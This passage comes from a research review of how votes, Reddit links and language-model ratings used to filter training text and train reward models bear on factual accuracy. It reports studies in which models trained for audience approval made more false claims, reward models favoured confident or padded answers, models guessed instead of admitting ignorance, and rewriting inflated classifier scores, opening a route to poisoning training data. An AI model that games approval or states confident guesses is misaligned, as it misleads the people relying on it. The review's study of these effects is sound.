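| FineWeb-Edu | 1.19 | 1.49 |
| Nvidia, first version | 1.17 | 1.60 |
| Nvidia, second version | 1.18 | 1.59 |

About 6% of the documents failed the FineWeb-Edu classifier at the usual cut-off of 3 but passed after rewriting (the paper's abstract gives 7%). Scores rose in all 26 subject areas the researchers examined.

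Some of the increase may be deserved, because rewriting can remove menus and advertisements, and a clearly organised page may teach people more than a messy one. But if the rewriting model followed its instructions, the pages became no more accurate. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz warn that someone could use the same method to get a false claim into training data.

The problem seems to begin with the large model's ratings. When three master's students rated each of 100 documents by the FineWeb-Edu criteria, their scores averaged 0.77 points lower than those from a newer version of Llama 3. The researchers had picked documents whose scores changed most with rewriting, so the gap may be smaller for ordinary pages.

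*TBDFiltering* (Busa-Fekete, Zimmert and colleagues, 2026), a newer method from Google, reduces the number of pages that the large language model has to read. It first groups pages by similarity, with small groups nested inside larger ones. The model then rates a sample from a group, using the FineWeb-Edu instructions. If nearly all of the sample is good, the method keeps the whole group, and if nearly all of it is bad, it discards the group. Otherwise it splits the group and repeats the process.

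The researchers prove that, with high probability, the pages kept this way will have a high average rating. They treat the language model's rating as a page's true quality, so the proof doesn't guarantee that the pages are factually accurate. Grouping could make factual errors harder to remove. If two pages were identical except that one gave the visa limit as six months and the other as nine, they would almost certainly be in the same group. The program would then keep both or discard both, even if the language model could identify the wrong one.

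### Tests against factual accuracy

The comparison of news outlets by Gururangan and colleagues appears to be the only test of any of these filters against factual accuracy. Developers usually judge a filter by training a model on the filtered text and testing it on benchmarks. *DataComp-LM* used 53 benchmarks, including one with 219 questions about popular misconceptions. A model's answers to these questions can't show which false pages got through the filter, or whether a different filter would have stopped them.

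These filters may still make a corpus more accurate as a side effect of removing junk, if spam and garbled pages contain more errors than well-written pages do. But a filter that removed only junk would keep every well-written page that contains an error. Those pages would make up a larger share of the remaining text, as the confident errors did in the earlier example of 2,000 answers.

Whether real filters also remove some of these errors depends on their lift among well-written pages. Researchers could start to measure this with existing material. Gururangan and colleagues released their rebuilt filter, and other teams have checked forum answers, such as the 249 from Qatar Living and the 1,429 about Java security. Scoring these answers with the filter would show whether the true or secure ones pass more often. The estimates would be rough because short answers and code differ from the web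 pages the filters normally handle.

A stricter test would use pairs of pages that differ only in one claim, which is true in one version and false in the other. A classifier that averages over words would give the two versions almost the same score, as in the visa example. Filters based on a language model's ratings might do better, particularly if developers asked the model whether each page's claims were true.

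## Training experiments with popular text and vote labels

To see what a model learns from popular text, researchers train one model on it and another on something else, then compare the two. An audit of the filtered text can't show this. Most teams have tested general ability, for instance with school science questions, but few have tested truthfulness.

### Two reference sets from Reddit

*DataComp-LM* directly compares reference sets. For each set, the researchers trained a classifier, kept the 10% of web pages it scored highest, and trained a model with 6.9 billion parameters on 138 billion tokens from those pages.

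| Reference set | 22 core tests | All 53 tests | MMLU |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Reddit answers (ELI5) and OpenHermes | 41.0 | 21.4 | 29.2% |
| Wikipedia, Reddit-linked pages and books, as for GPT-3 | 37.5 | 20.0 | 24.4% |
| Wikipedia | 35.7 | 19.1 | 27.0% |
| Reddit-linked pages | 34.7 | 18.7 | 25.0% |

On the core and 53-test averages, 0 is the score expected from guessing and 100 is a perfect score. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. Guessing scores about 25% on it, so two of these models had learned almost nothing it measures.

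Reddit's voters helped choose the material in both the best and the worst of these reference sets, so voting alone can't explain the gap between them. The question-and-answer format is a likelier reason. But half of the best set was also synthetic, and the comparison didn't include a filter that used the Reddit answers alone. The filter that learned from Reddit links may have hurt performance. A model of the same size trained on RefinedWeb, a corpus filtered with simple rules and no classifier, scored 36.9 on the core tests, though RefinedWeb's developers also extracted the text from web pages differently.

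On tests of general ability, a model trained on the finished corpus from the filter that used Reddit answers outperformed one trained on FineWeb-Edu, which relies on a language model's ratings. The scores were 44.1 to 38.7 on the core tests and 38.3% to 26.3% on MMLU. Both models had about 7 billion parameters and trained on about 140 billion tokens.

These averages are a poor measure of truthfulness, because only one of the 53 tests covers popular misconceptions. If a filter made a model 10 points worse on that test, the overall average would fall by about 0.2 points, much less than the 1.4-point gap between the top two rows of the table.

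Other filters have since done better on benchmarks. *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* compared four classifiers by training billion-parameter models on 20 billion tokens each. The DataComp-LM classifier, which used Reddit answers, averaged 51.4% on nine benchmarks, practically the same as the 51.3% for a filter that used ratings from Llama. BETR averaged 53.8%, but it had an advantage because it ranks pages by how well they match benchmark tests. None of the nine benchmarks measures truthfulness.

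### How strict the filter should be

In *DataComp-LM*, stricter filtering raised the core score from 38.7 with 20% of pages kept to 39.8 with 15% and 41.0 with 10%. Gao, whose classifier learned from Reddit-linked pages, found that stricter filtering eventually hurt performance. On almost every test, the best of Gao's 1.3-billion-parameter models was not the one trained on the most heavily filtered text.

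The decline was especially sudden on PubmedQA, a test about medical research. Text resembling medical abstracts also became rare at a milder level of filtering than text resembling books. A filter trained on the pages Reddit users link to may therefore discard text that a model needs for medical questions, even if it is accurate. Gao did not expect the exact thresholds to hold for other classifiers or tests, which may explain why the two studies disagree.

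OpenAI's filter for GPT-3 discarded about 98.7% of documents, a larger share than Gao ever discarded. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, supports the filter with evidence that it improved the prediction of other text samples, which is not a measure of truthfulness.

### Popular posts and ignored ones

Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, tested popularity more directly. They continued pretraining four finished models, with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, on posts from Twitter (now X). Their "junk" set held posts of fewer than 30 tokens with more than 500 likes, reposts, replies and quotes in total. The control set held posts of more than 100 tokens with no likes, reposts, replies or quotes. Each set had about 1.2 million tokens. They then gave every model the same brief training in following instructions.

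For Llama 3 8B, they also ran versions in which the two sets differed only in popularity or only in length.

| How the sets differed | Science questions, control | Science questions, junk | Long-text tasks, control | Long-text tasks, junk |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Popularity | 70.7% | 54.1% | 83.9% | 70.2% |
| Length | 75.2% | 65.2% | 90.1% | 73.2% |
| Both | 72.1% | 57.2% | 89.7% | 71.0% |

Training on popular posts made the model worse at science questions than training on ignored posts did, and popularity affected performance on those questions more than length did. The model scored 77.2% without any of these posts, so even the control text lowered its score somewhat.

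Much of the drop in the model's score on science questions reflected a loss of reasoning rather than accuracy. After training on short, popular posts, the model gave no reasoning in 84% of its failures. It scored 4.6 points below the control model when it had to answer directly, and 14.9 points below when the researchers asked for step-by-step reasoning. Xing and colleagues did not check whether the popular posts were less accurate than the ignored ones, or whether the model became more likely to repeat false claims.

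Popular posts on X also differ from popular forum answers. Posts on X don't have to answer a question, and their popularity count includes angry replies but subtracts nothing for disapproval. In *WorldPM*, a study of reward models trained on votes, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) found that very short replies are rare on Stack Exchange and that longer ones tend to get slightly more votes. Short jokes on Reddit are probably the closest forum match to popular posts on X. Xing and colleagues limit their conclusions to X, so their experiment gives model builders a reason to test popular forum text but doesn't estimate its effect.

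### Writing for an audience's approval

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained models to win approval and measured the effect on accuracy. Two models with 8 billion parameters, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1, wrote sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign statements from politicians' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. GPT-4o mini played an audience of 20 people, who chose between two versions of each message. El and Zou then trained the models on the winning versions and, in one variant, also on the audience's comments. They used a larger model, GPT-4o, to check for false claims in messages written before and after training.

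The figures below are for the variant with comments.

| Messages with false claims | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Sales pitches | 0.9% | 1.3% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Campaign statements | 5.7% | 7.2% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media posts | 1.7% | 4.8% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

The 188.6% rise in disinformation highlighted in the paper's summary is the change in Qwen's social media posts from 1.7% to 4.8%, or about three more posts in every hundred. Llama's posts became both more accurate and more popular with the audience, so approval and accuracy can rise together, but false claims became more common in five of the six comparisons. The baseline models had no extra training, so some of the change could come from the training itself rather than the audience's taste.

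In one case, an article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing, and the trained model wrote that 80 people had died. The audience couldn't have noticed the error because it saw only the messages, not the article. Forum readers are in a similar position when they vote on a claim they can't check. But they can also test code, comment on answers and downvote them, and an asker can tell that the advice failed if the program still crashes.

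### Turning votes into preference pairs

To train a reward model on votes, researchers must decide which of two answers counts as preferred. The Stanford Human Preferences dataset contains 385,000 pairs of Reddit comments from 18 subreddits, on subjects from cooking to legal advice. According to *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026), the preferred comment is the one with the higher score, provided it was posted later than the other. *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) explains that this rule avoids favouring older comments, and that an earlier dataset of ELI5 answers lacked this correction.

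In the Python example, the faulty answer came first and beat the correct one by 46 votes to 3. The Stanford rule would leave this pair out, which is better than teaching a reward model to prefer the faulty code. But it would also leave out every pair in which the better answer came first and won. In the pairs that remain, the preferred comment is always the later one, so a reward model could learn to favour signs that a comment was written late, such as references to earlier comments. The rule also can't remove votes that a comment got for its confident tone.

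The usual rules for Stack Exchange use acceptance as well as votes. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), which used 5.8 million Stack Exchange pairs, gives each answer the value

log₂(1 + upvotes), rounded to the nearest whole number, plus 1 if the asker accepted it.

Answers with a negative vote count get −1. Under this formula, answers with 41 and 40 votes both get 5, so neither counts as better. Acceptance adds about as much as doubling the votes. Wang and colleagues instead treat acceptance as one extra upvote, which barely changes a popular answer's score. Neither formula takes into account when an answer was posted, and both would score the faulty Python answer higher, by 7 to 2 under the first and 47 to 3 under the second.

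*VPO* (2024) uses vote counts to set how strongly a model should prefer one answer, so a narrow win counts for less than a large one. It also takes at most five pairs from each Reddit post so that the busiest threads don't dominate. The weighting makes better use of votes as a record of what people liked, but it would give the 46-to-3 mistake extra weight.

Large vote gaps also did little to help reward models recognize correct answers. Wang and colleagues trained separate models on Stack Exchange answer pairs with small and large gaps, then tested how often each scored a correct answer above a wrong one on questions with known solutions. Models trained on gaps of one or two votes did so 59.4% of the time, compared with 60.5% for those trained on gaps of at least 11. In the earlier game with Reddit images, a large difference in rank did make people's preferences much easier to predict, so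 a wide margin may be better evidence of what people like than of what is true.

### How much of a vote the text can predict

*KARMA* (2026) trained a reward model to predict Reddit karma from the text of a post and comment. The model sorted 70.8% of unseen comments from many subreddits correctly into two classes of popularity. The paper mentions earlier work on Reddit in which posting time and the author's history were highly influential, so some of what drives votes isn't in the text.

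Answer length accounts for some of what is predictable about votes. Early in training, Wang and colleagues' reward model picked the preferred answer 82% of the time when it was the longer of the two and 57% when it was the shorter. Voters also favoured longer answers, but the model exaggerated their preference. Larger models and more training data reduced this bias, mainly because the model slowly got better at pairs where voters preferred the shorter answer.

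*A Long Way to Go* (2023) found that rewards rose strongly with answer length in reward models trained on Stack Exchange votes, on comparisons by paid raters and on preferences generated by a language model. For the last two, most of the improvement from training a language model against the reward came from longer answers. The paper does not draw that conclusion for Stack Exchange votes.

The evidence on tone comes from reward models in general. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) added a high or low confidence score to the end of identical answers. The reward models consistently preferred the high-confidence version, whether the answer was originally the better or the worse of its pair. Hosking and colleagues found that people miss more errors in assertive text, and they offer preliminary evidence that training on human preferences makes a model's writing more assertive. Neither study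 shows whether forum votes teach a preference for confident writing more strongly than paid comparisons do.

### WebGPT and paid comparisons

In 2021 OpenAI paid people to compare answers from its *WebGPT* system and trained a reward model on about 16,000 of these comparisons instead of on votes. WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters, searched the web and answered questions from ELI5 with references. The people comparing its answers were told to look for relevance, coherence and support from trustworthy sources. The system wrote 64 answers to each question and kept the one the reward model scored highest.

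The 69% preference for these answers over top-voted Reddit ones does not test votes as training labels, because the researchers did not train a reward model on Reddit votes for comparison. The raters also had only brief instructions and saw no references, which made it hard to check facts. The researchers gave more weight to another comparison, in which raters preferred the model's answers 56% of the time over answers people wrote using the same search tool. Both sets of answers in that comparison included references.

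### What 15 million pairs taught a reward model

Forum votes are far cheaper than paid comparisons. *PrefPalette* (2025) took 6.8 million preference pairs from one year of Reddit, and Wang and colleagues collected 15 million from Stack Exchange. Xu and colleagues paid their experts $3.25 per pair, and at that rate 15 million comparisons would cost about $49 million.

Wang and colleagues, most of them at the Chinese company Alibaba, used their pairs to train reward models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters. They then tested whether the models could pick the correct answer from new pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. These six tests covered mathematics, programming, science and following instructions. The largest model kept improving on all six with more training votes, while the smallest improved on none. On tests of predicting which answer people or GPT-4 had preferred, more votes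 brought no steady improvement at any size.

Stack Exchange was also the best source. With 800,000 pairs from each site, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on Stack Exchange votes chose the correct answer 62.1% of the time, compared with 59.4% when trained on votes from Reddit and 57.7% when trained on votes from Quora, another question-and-answer site. Guessing would give 50%.

The most relevant test compared answers with versions into which someone had inserted a factual error. The vote-trained model scored the version without the error higher about 90% of the time, apparently after an adjustment for length and formatting. This is good evidence that training on votes can make a reward model penalise factual errors.

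Developers would normally take a reward model trained on votes and train it further on other preference data. The table below compares reward models with and without prior training on votes. It gives unadjusted scores because a language model in training would receive the raw rewards.

| Parameters | Other preference pairs | Errors spotted, no votes | Errors spotted, votes | Exam answers, no votes | Exam answers, votes |
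|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 7 billion | 7,000 | 51.9% | 65.1% | 63.2% | 66.2% |
| 7 billion | 100,000 | 57.4% | 66.7% | 65.5% | 66.2% |
| 7 billion | 800,000 | 57.0% | 66.7% | 67.6% | 70.2% |
| 72 billion | 7,000 | 77.5% | 76.0% | 70.0% | 74.7% |
| 72 billion | 100,000 | 70.9% | 70.5% | 72.1% | 74.9% |
| 72 billion | 800,000 | 77.1% | 75.6% | 78.5% | 79.3% |

Training on vote labels made the smaller models considerably better at spotting inserted errors but made no clear difference for the larger ones. The percentages are consistent with a test of 258 comparisons. If so, the drops in the last three rows amount to between one and four comparisons each. On exam questions, vote labels helped every model, but the largest gained less than a point when it was also trained on 800,000 other pairs.

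Some of the votes probably favoured wrong answers. In another experiment, the researchers dropped pairs in which an existing reward model disagreed with the voters. For Stack Exchange, this notably improved results only on the tests with known correct answers.

### From useful votes to accurate answers

A reward model can be more accurate than the votes it learned from. Suppose that a correct answer beats a wrong one in 60% of pairs. By the formula that reward models use, training will then tend to rate the correct answer higher by

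ln(0.6 / 0.4) ≈ 0.41.

If the model can identify the correct answer, it will rate that answer higher every time, even though voters chose it only 60% of the time. Random mistakes by voters cancel out, as in Condorcet's theorem. This may explain how votes that only roughly track truth could produce a model that catches 90% of inserted errors.

Mistakes that voters share do not cancel out. Suppose that a confident answer beats a hesitant one in two-thirds of pairs when both are equally correct. Confidence then adds ln 2, or about 0.69, to the reward, more than the 0.41 that correctness adds. If the two effects add up, the reward model will score a confident wrong answer 0.28 points higher than a hesitant correct one. A language model trained against these rewards would learn to be correct where it can, but it would also learn to sound confident when it is wrong.

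The test with inserted errors would probably miss this problem, because adding an error to an answer usually leaves its tone unchanged. The same benchmark includes versions of its answers in different styles, but Wang and colleagues left these out and used their own adjustment, which covers only length and formatting. They acknowledge that it does not account for other influences, such as emotional preferences. None of their tests used wrong answers that forum voters had favoured.

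*Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) offers similar evidence that general progress in pretraining doesn't guarantee progress on truth. The paper gave models examples of claims that were obviously true or false, such as "The Renaissance began in Japan", then asked about common misconceptions and surprising truths, such as the fact that a day on Mercury lasts longer than a year there. A model that goes by what sounds true will fail this test. As pretraining continued, the models did not steadily improve, but switched back and forth between following truth and following plausibility. The paper did not compare popular text with other text, so votes may have had no part in this.

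Replacing votes with a reward for factual accuracy can bring back some of the same problems. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) found that several such rewards could favour length, format or brevity over accuracy. One reward rose when a model padded a biography with true but irrelevant claims. For every method that produced long answers, about two-fifths of those answers contained such padding.

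Even text that passes a fact check may not produce the most accurate model. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) compared two ways of removing doubtful claims from finetuning text. One kept only claims that outside documents supported, and the other used the model's own internal estimate of what was true. The text filtered the second way contained more claims that the documents didn't support, but the model trained on it made fewer such claims.

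## Tests of truthfulness in trained models

Forum text used to train a model often contains both the right answer to a question and a popular wrong one. Researchers have tested which answer finished models give, and have trained small models on mixtures of true and false statements to find out why.

### Imitative falsehoods and TruthfulQA

An imitative falsehood is a false statement that a model produces because it is common in the model's training text. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions written to provoke such statements, on subjects from health and law to conspiracy theories. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the largest version of GPT-3 answered that you will have seven years of bad luck. A version 500 times smaller answered only that a mirror is glass that reflects light, and that you can't see anything if you smash it.

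Lin and colleagues began with questions that some people get wrong because of a misconception. They tested these on the largest GPT-3 and dropped any that it consistently answered correctly, which left 437. They then wrote 380 similar questions without testing them on the model.

An answer counted as truthful if it asserted nothing false, so "No comment" passed. The best model, GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthfulness, gave truthful answers to 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for a person with internet access. Only 21% of the model's answers were both true and informative, compared with 87% of the person's, so most of the model's truthful answers told the reader very little.

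Larger models were generally less truthful. The largest GPT-Neo/J model was 17% less truthful than one 60 times smaller. This could be partly because smaller models' answers contain less information and so have fewer chances to be wrong. But larger models also did worse when choosing between true and false answers that the researchers supplied.

The method of choosing questions could also have caused this result, since Lin and colleagues had kept questions that the largest GPT-3 got wrong. They give three reasons to think that imitation explains much of it:

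- GPT-Neo/J showed the same trend, although they had not used it to choose questions.
- They changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia with the same form. Larger models did better on these control questions.
- Rewording the original questions made little difference to the scores.

This is good evidence that the misconceptions, rather than the phrasing of the questions, caused the false answers. But the researchers inferred imitation from the pattern of answers and did not look for the false claims in the training text. The models they tested included GPT-2, which OpenAI trained on pages linked from Reddit. The model families differed in too many other ways for the comparison to show whether votes mattered.

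### Later criticism of the test

Many developers used a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA in which several of the wrong options often mean the same thing. Since only one option can be right, a test-taker can rule all of those out. In *Gaming TruthfulQA*, Alex Turner (TurnTrout, 2025) calculated that a test-taker using simple rules like this could in theory score 79.6% without seeing the questions.

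In response, Evans, Chua and Lin released a version with one true and one false answer per question (*New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*, 2025). Nearly all the models they tested did better on it than on the old version, so the models had probably not been relying on the shortcut.

The true answers still look different from the false ones. *Judging by the cover*, an audit of the test, found that 25% of true answers open with a negation such as "No", compared with 6% of false ones. An opening negation therefore has a lift of about 4, much higher than any popularity signal in the Java security audit. True answers also tend to be slightly longer and more hedged.

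The finding that larger models are less truthful no longer holds. *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* reports that the most capable models often score highest, and that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic, was probably close to human performance. Scores now seem to rise with size even among base models, which have had only pretraining. Models therefore need not become more prone to absorbing popular errors as they grow, but researchers still disagree about how models distinguish truth from error in text that contains both.

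### Repeating the commonest claim

The simplest account is that a model gives the answer that appeared most often in its training text. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found that models recall facts more reliably the more often those facts appear there.

Frequency can also pull a model towards a wrong answer. In *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026), researchers continued training several models on text about invented people, in which a cue word appeared more often with the wrong person than with the right one. In all nine runs, the models preferred the wrong person more strongly as the pairing became more lopsided. The effect was about ten times larger in one model than in another.

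Even a model that only copied the frequencies of answers in its training data would often be right, because errors tend to vary. Suppose 40 answers to a question are correct and 60 are wrong, with ten answers making each of six different mistakes. The correct answer is then the most common one, but it would not be if all 60 wrong answers made the same mistake.

Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested whether models favour the truth beyond what frequency explains. He trained small models on mathematics problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In one set of texts the errors were random. In another, every problem of a given type had the same false rule applied to it. He then measured

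share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + ΣP(false)),

where the sum covers every wrong solution that his program could have generated. A model that only matched frequencies would score 50%.

When the false solutions contained random errors, a model with 86 million parameters assigned 59% of the probability to the correct solution. With a consistent false rule, it assigned 49%, so it showed no preference for the correct solution. Models with up to 3 billion parameters gave similar results. When false solutions followed a consistent rule and outnumbered correct ones by 60 to 40, the model preferred the false solution in 72% of pairs. At 80 to 20, it did so in 90% of pairs.

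The one exception was a false rule that affected only the first multiplication in a solution. The truth had a slight advantage over it, and Krestnikov could not explain why. The models were tiny by current standards, and he makes no claims about commercial ones. But the main result resembles the difference between voters' random mistakes, which cancel out, and the mistakes they share. The faulty Python answer about remove() is a shared mistake, because everyone who makes it recommends the same loop.

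On this account, style makes no difference. If a popular error and the truth appear in the same confident tone, the model outputs whichever appeared more often in its training data. Filtering that data by votes helps only if it removes more copies of the error than of the truth.

### Inferring what kind of author is writing

*Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) proposes that a model learns to recognise personas, which are groups of authors who write alike and are similarly truthful. A model could then give a true answer that was rare in its training text if the question and its wording pointed to a truthful persona.

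Their first experiment used Alpaca, an early chat model. Before Alpaca began answering a TruthfulQA question, a simple classifier using its internal activations could predict better than chance whether the answer would be truthful. The researchers then trained Alpaca further on true or false answers to some TruthfulQA questions and tested it on others. They also tried training it on two ordinary question sets, TriviaQA and MS MARCO, to check whether practice at answering questions was enough to make it more truthful.

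| Further training | TruthfulQA, automatic judge | TruthfulQA, human judges | Other misconceptions, human judges |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 39.0% | 31.7% | 54.2% |
| True answers | 74.4% | 58.0% | 59.4% |
| False answers | 9.8% | 6.7% | 30.7% |
| TriviaQA | 24.4% | 15.2% | 45.3% |
| MS MARCO | 37.8% | 21.3% | 49.2% |

The training and test questions were about unrelated facts, so Alpaca could not have learned the test answers from its training. Joshi and colleagues conclude that training switched it to a truthful persona. But Alpaca could also have learned patterns common in the test's correct answers, such as starting with "No", and they acknowledge that "no" is often correct on TruthfulQA. On the separate set of misconceptions, training on true answers raised the score by only five points, well within the margin of error. The drop after training on false answers was much larger and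 is harder to dismiss.

For a more controlled test, the researchers created artificial arithmetic data. Each operator had a true and a false meaning, such as addition and subtraction, so "3 op 2" might equal 5 or 1. Each equation began with the name of its author.

1. In one set of training texts, authors A and B nearly always used the true meanings of all four operators, and C nearly always used the false ones. In the other, each of the three was truthful about only two operators, with little overlap.
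2. Four more authors, D to G, appeared with only three of the operators. G was truthful about all three and D about none.
3. The researchers then asked the trained model to complete equations by these authors with the fourth operator.

In the first set, the model used the true meaning of the fourth operator for G and the false one for D. In the second, it mostly used the false meaning for G, because the author who most resembled G had used it. Truthful authors helped the model only when they had something in common.

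Joshi and colleagues could also usually recover both the true and the false result of an equation from the activations of a model trained on the first set, whoever the equation's author was. This suggests that models represent both answers at once. If larger models work the same way, later training might only need to change which answer the model gives.

If the persona account is right, a model should have trouble with popular errors that look like popular truths. The person who recommended remove() writes like any experienced programmer and may be right about everything else. Nothing in the style of that answer would lead the model to group it with the work of untruthful authors, so the model would probably repeat it. The model should do better with errors that have a distinctive style, such as conspiracy theories.

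### Learning which sources are reliable

A third possibility is that a model learns more from some texts than from others while it is still training. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, tested this on a model with 2.8 billion parameters. They gave famous people random aliases, so that "xyz" might stand for Cleopatra, and trained the model in two stages:

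1. The model saw definitions of aliases along with questions and answers about them. Each definition began with one of two random strings, which acted as the names of sources. Definitions from the first source always agreed with the answers, and those from the second never did.
2. The model saw definitions of new aliases from both sources, with no questions or answers.

Afterwards, the model answered questions about the new aliases better when their definitions came from the reliable source. The strings had no meaning of their own, so the model must have learned the difference between them in the first stage. The effect was small but statistically clear, and it was stronger in larger models. In one test, however, the model learned even more from a third source it had never seen, which the researchers could not explain. They also used only artificial data.

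They then made the sources less consistent. When each source was right half the time, the source made no difference, and the model absorbed definitions according to whether they fitted the answers. When the first source was right 95% of the time and the second wrong 95% of the time, the model absorbed false definitions from the first more readily than true ones from the second. A forum where confident answers are usually right could therefore lead a model to absorb the confident answers that are wrong. If confident answers were right no more often than others, tone would carry no information about accuracy, and the model would have to rely on agreement with other text.

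Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, found similar behaviour with ordinary writing styles. They invented 1,000 people and trained a model on conflicting biographies of each. The model favoured facts written in a newspaper style over those in a social media style 61% of the time, and correctly spelled text over misspelled text 60% of the time. It showed no preference between newspaper and scientific styles (50.3%). We would expect roughly the same result if a popular error and the truth were equally polished.

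Li and colleagues suggest that models prefer a style because text in that style usually agrees with other text. To test this, they added neutral text that supported the novel-style biographies over the newspaper ones by nine to one. The model then preferred the novel style, even for people the added text did not mention.

In the invented collection of 2,000 answers, most answers that passed the vote filter were confident, but the hedged ones were more often correct. Where the two kinds disagree, a model that repeats the most common claim would follow the confident answers, while a model that has learned which style is more reliable would lean towards the hedged ones. Training a model on such a mixture could help show which of these it does.

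The three accounts could all be partly true, but none fully explains Krestnikov's result with random errors, since his correct and false solutions were equally common and had the same format. All three suggest that a widely repeated error in a respectable style is among the hardest for a model to reject. The model is most likely to reject it if enough other text contradicts it, such as Python documentation that explains what happens when a loop deletes items.

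### Why error-free text can still produce confident errors

Language models also give false answers that don't come from popular errors. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, prove that pretraining would lead to errors even if every sentence in the training text were true. Their main example is birthdays. They asked a leading open model for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

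The proof compares writing true statements with the easier task of recognising them. Imagine an even mixture of true statements and random false ones, and sort them by whether the language model gives each more than a certain probability. Then

error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in sorting − (number of valid statements / number of false ones) − δ,

where δ measures miscalibration, the gap between the probabilities a model gives and how often such statements actually occur. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model that has never seen a person's birthday can do no better than chance and sorts about half the statements wrongly. There are 364 wrong dates for each right one, which makes the second term tiny. If the model is also well calibrated, nearly every such birthday it writes will be wrong.

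The number of facts that appear only once in the training text is a useful guide to how many are missing altogether. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect a base model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

Unlike imitative falsehoods, which repeat claims that appear often in a model's training data, these errors involve facts that appear rarely or never. If one popular answer and three ignored ones contain the same correct fact, a vote filter that keeps only the popular answer leaves a single copy. Strict filtering could therefore reduce popular misconceptions while causing more guessing about obscure facts.

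Kalai and colleagues treat errors copied from the training text as a separate problem that would add to their minimum. Calibration is less reassuring when the text contains popular errors. If 60% of the answers to a question give the same false claim, a model that assigns that claim a probability of 60% matches its text perfectly.

A model could avoid these errors by saying "I don't know", but most tests discourage it. Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. A model that is 60% sure therefore expects 0.6 points from guessing and none from admitting doubt. They propose telling models to answer only if their confidence is above some level t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for mistakes. With t at 0.9, a mistake costs nine points, so the same guess would bring

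0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 9 = −3 points

on average, and the model does better to abstain.

Some theorists think that no grading scheme could remove these errors completely. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes a proof that no language model can be right about every possible input. Kalai and colleagues reply that a program could answer a fixed list of questions from a database and say "I don't know" to everything else. It would never state a falsehood, but it would leave most questions unanswered.

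### What later training changes

Training after pretraining seems to reduce imitative falsehoods. Evans and colleagues found that on TruthfulQA, base models scored well below chat models of similar general ability. Kalai and colleagues cite several studies in which later training reduced common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

Reinforcement learning (training by reward) can make a model's expressed certainty less reliable. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's charts for GPT-4, a 2023 model, on multiple-choice questions. Before this training, the probabilities it gave to its answers closely matched how often they were right. Afterwards, the match was worse. A review, *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), points to reward models' tendency to favour confident answers, which can give a plausible invention a higher score than an admission of ignorance. The GPT-4 result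 can't show whether forum votes would have the same effect.

A model can therefore become more truthful about well-known myths while becoming more overconfident about everything else. A developer who tests only for misconceptions would see the improvement but not the overconfidence.

### Where current models stand

Most newer tests use questions about precise facts rather than common misconceptions. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) includes questions that matter to many users, have answers in Wikipedia, and are difficult for models. Such tests reveal more about guessing and gaps in knowledge than about popular errors.

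Tests show that trained models still guess too much. On *AA-Omniscience* (2025), which deducts points for wrong answers, only three leading models scored above zero at its launch in November. The best, Claude 4.1 Opus, answered 36% of the questions correctly but came first because it made relatively few false claims. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) compared leading models on another test, SimpleQA Verified, and found none that combined wide coverage with few errors. Most attempted nearly every question and made many errors, while those that abstained more also withheld correct answers.

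Anthropic's reports on its 2026 models describe uneven progress. In June, the company reported that Claude Sonnet 5 was markedly less prone to false claims and flattery than Sonnet 4.6. In July, it found "a surprising number of cases" in which Claude Opus 5 confidently gave an answer it was unsure of. In September, it reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 abstained less often on factual questions than Mythos 5 and gave more correct and more incorrect answers. Their overall scores were nearly the same, so the main difference was that Mythos 5.1 guessed more often.

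The test results that developers publish for their own models can be hard to interpret. Two Stanford researchers quoted in Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) said that OpenAI's report on GPT-6 Astra does not always properly explain how the company ran its tests.

Looking facts up helps models a great deal, and *SimpleQA Verified* (2025) reports nearly perfect scores when they can use tools. But search also exposes models to forum posts again, this time as text they read while answering. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) found that models prefer sources with a better reputation when texts disagree. That preference is not fully dependable. In *The SMeL Test* (2025), researchers told models to ignore an unreliable source when writing a summary, but in one comparison the source still influenced 29% of summaries by GPT-4o and 24% of those by Gemini 2.5 Pro, both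 older models now.

### Tracing a falsehood back to votes

A chatbot that recommends calling remove() inside a loop may not have learned this from the upvoted answer. The same advice may also appear in tutorials, blogs and copies of the original post, and the model could have learned it from any of them. It might also have made the mistake by guessing, without any false source.

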